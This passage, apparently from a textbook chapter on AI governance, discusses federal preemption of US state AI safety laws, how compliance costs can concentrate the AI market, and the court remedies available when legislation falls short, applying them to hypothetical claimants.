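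Opponents would rather have no state rules of this kind. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that winning the AI race required clearing "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures (CGTN, 2026). Companies also reasonably fear fifty conflicting laws, although New York modelled the final version of its law closely on California's.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The White House then proposed a national framework that would preempt state laws and create no new regulator. Congress had not enacted it by July 2026, according to the entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI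 policy documents. Wheeler objects in *The empty national AI policy framework* that without further action, accountability would remain voluntary and power concentrated.

The most important question about preemption is what replaces the state laws. If Congress enacted the same reporting duties with better inspectors, people in every state would be better protected. If it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act and left only the Accord, a promise that no one can enforce, large developers would no longer have a binding duty to report their incidents. The FTC could still investigate deception and unfair practices, as it began doing in 2026, but it would have no comparable reports.

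### Safety rules and concentration

Developer A could comply with all these measures and still have 45% of the market, so a government cannot answer a complaint about market power by pointing to its safety law.

A safety rule can increase concentration, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose testing, paperwork and an auditor cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to the larger one.

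California's revenue threshold avoids most of this problem by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties, but it means a small company could build a dangerous model and face much lighter rules. The EU's maximum fines, by contrast, can take a larger share of a small company's turnover. A company with turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to 3% of it, or €600 million. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, so one with turnover of €50 million could in theory owe 30% of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which makes such a penalty unlikely, but small firms may still have to reassure investors about it.

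A government could reduce costs for small firms by paying for tests or running them itself. It could also base the strictest duties on a model's capabilities instead of the company's size, if it had inspectors who could measure those capabilities.

### What a court can order

If protection does fall short, a court has several possible remedies, though few courts have all of them.

| Remedy | What the court does | Main weakness |
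|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States that the government has broken its duty | Politicians may respond slowly or not at all |
| Deadline to legislate | Gives parliament a date for changing the law | The new law may be weak, and the court may have to rule again |
| Order to decide | Makes an agency rule on a particular case | The agency may lawfully refuse again |
| Damages | Makes the state pay for the loss | The complainant must prove that the state's failure caused it |

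The South African court issued a declaration in *Grootboom*, but Irene Grootboom died in 2008 still without a permanent house. A declaration works best when the government is embarrassed to be in breach and knows how to fix the problem.

A deadline puts more pressure on politicians. In a 2021 climate case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out emission cuts for the years after 2030, and the legislature amended the law within months. A court can also say what will happen if parliament misses the deadline. In *Fourie* (2005), South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that same-sex couples must be able to marry and gave parliament a year to change the law. If parliament didn't act in time, new wording would be added to the marriage law automatically. Parliament passed its own law a day before the deadline.

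Damages for a failure to legislate are rarer. The European Court of Justice allowed them in *Francovich* (1991), after Italy failed to implement an EU directive protecting the wages of workers whose employers became insolvent. Under that line of cases, the rule the state broke must be intended to give individuals rights, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the loss. The €10 million award in *Centro Europa 7* rested on a different treaty, but the company's claim was also based on something specific, a licence that the state had failed to honour.

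The benefits claimant needs an order for a new decision. A tribunal could cancel the denial and require an official to reconsider her claim and give reasons. If she won the second time, the agency would normally owe her the missed payments. A declaration that the country's AI laws are inadequate might help later claimants, but it would take years and would not restore her benefits.

The newspaper is complaining about a missing law, so the best remedy is a deadline to legislate, ideally with a default rule. A constitutional court might give parliament 18 months to regulate cut-offs and, in the meantime, require AI developers to give reasons and a hearing. Few courts would go that far while four other companies sell access to models. In countries where constitutional rights influence private disputes, the newspaper would probably get its service back sooner by suing Developer A. It would struggle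 to win damages from the state, because it would have to prove that a better law would have prevented the cut-off.

The rival company's realistic remedy is an order making the competition agency decide its complaint, if the agency, like the European Commission, is required to rule on complaints. The company is unlikely to win damages, because it would have to show that the state broke a rule intended to give the company access to the in-house model, and none of the three responses contains such a rule.
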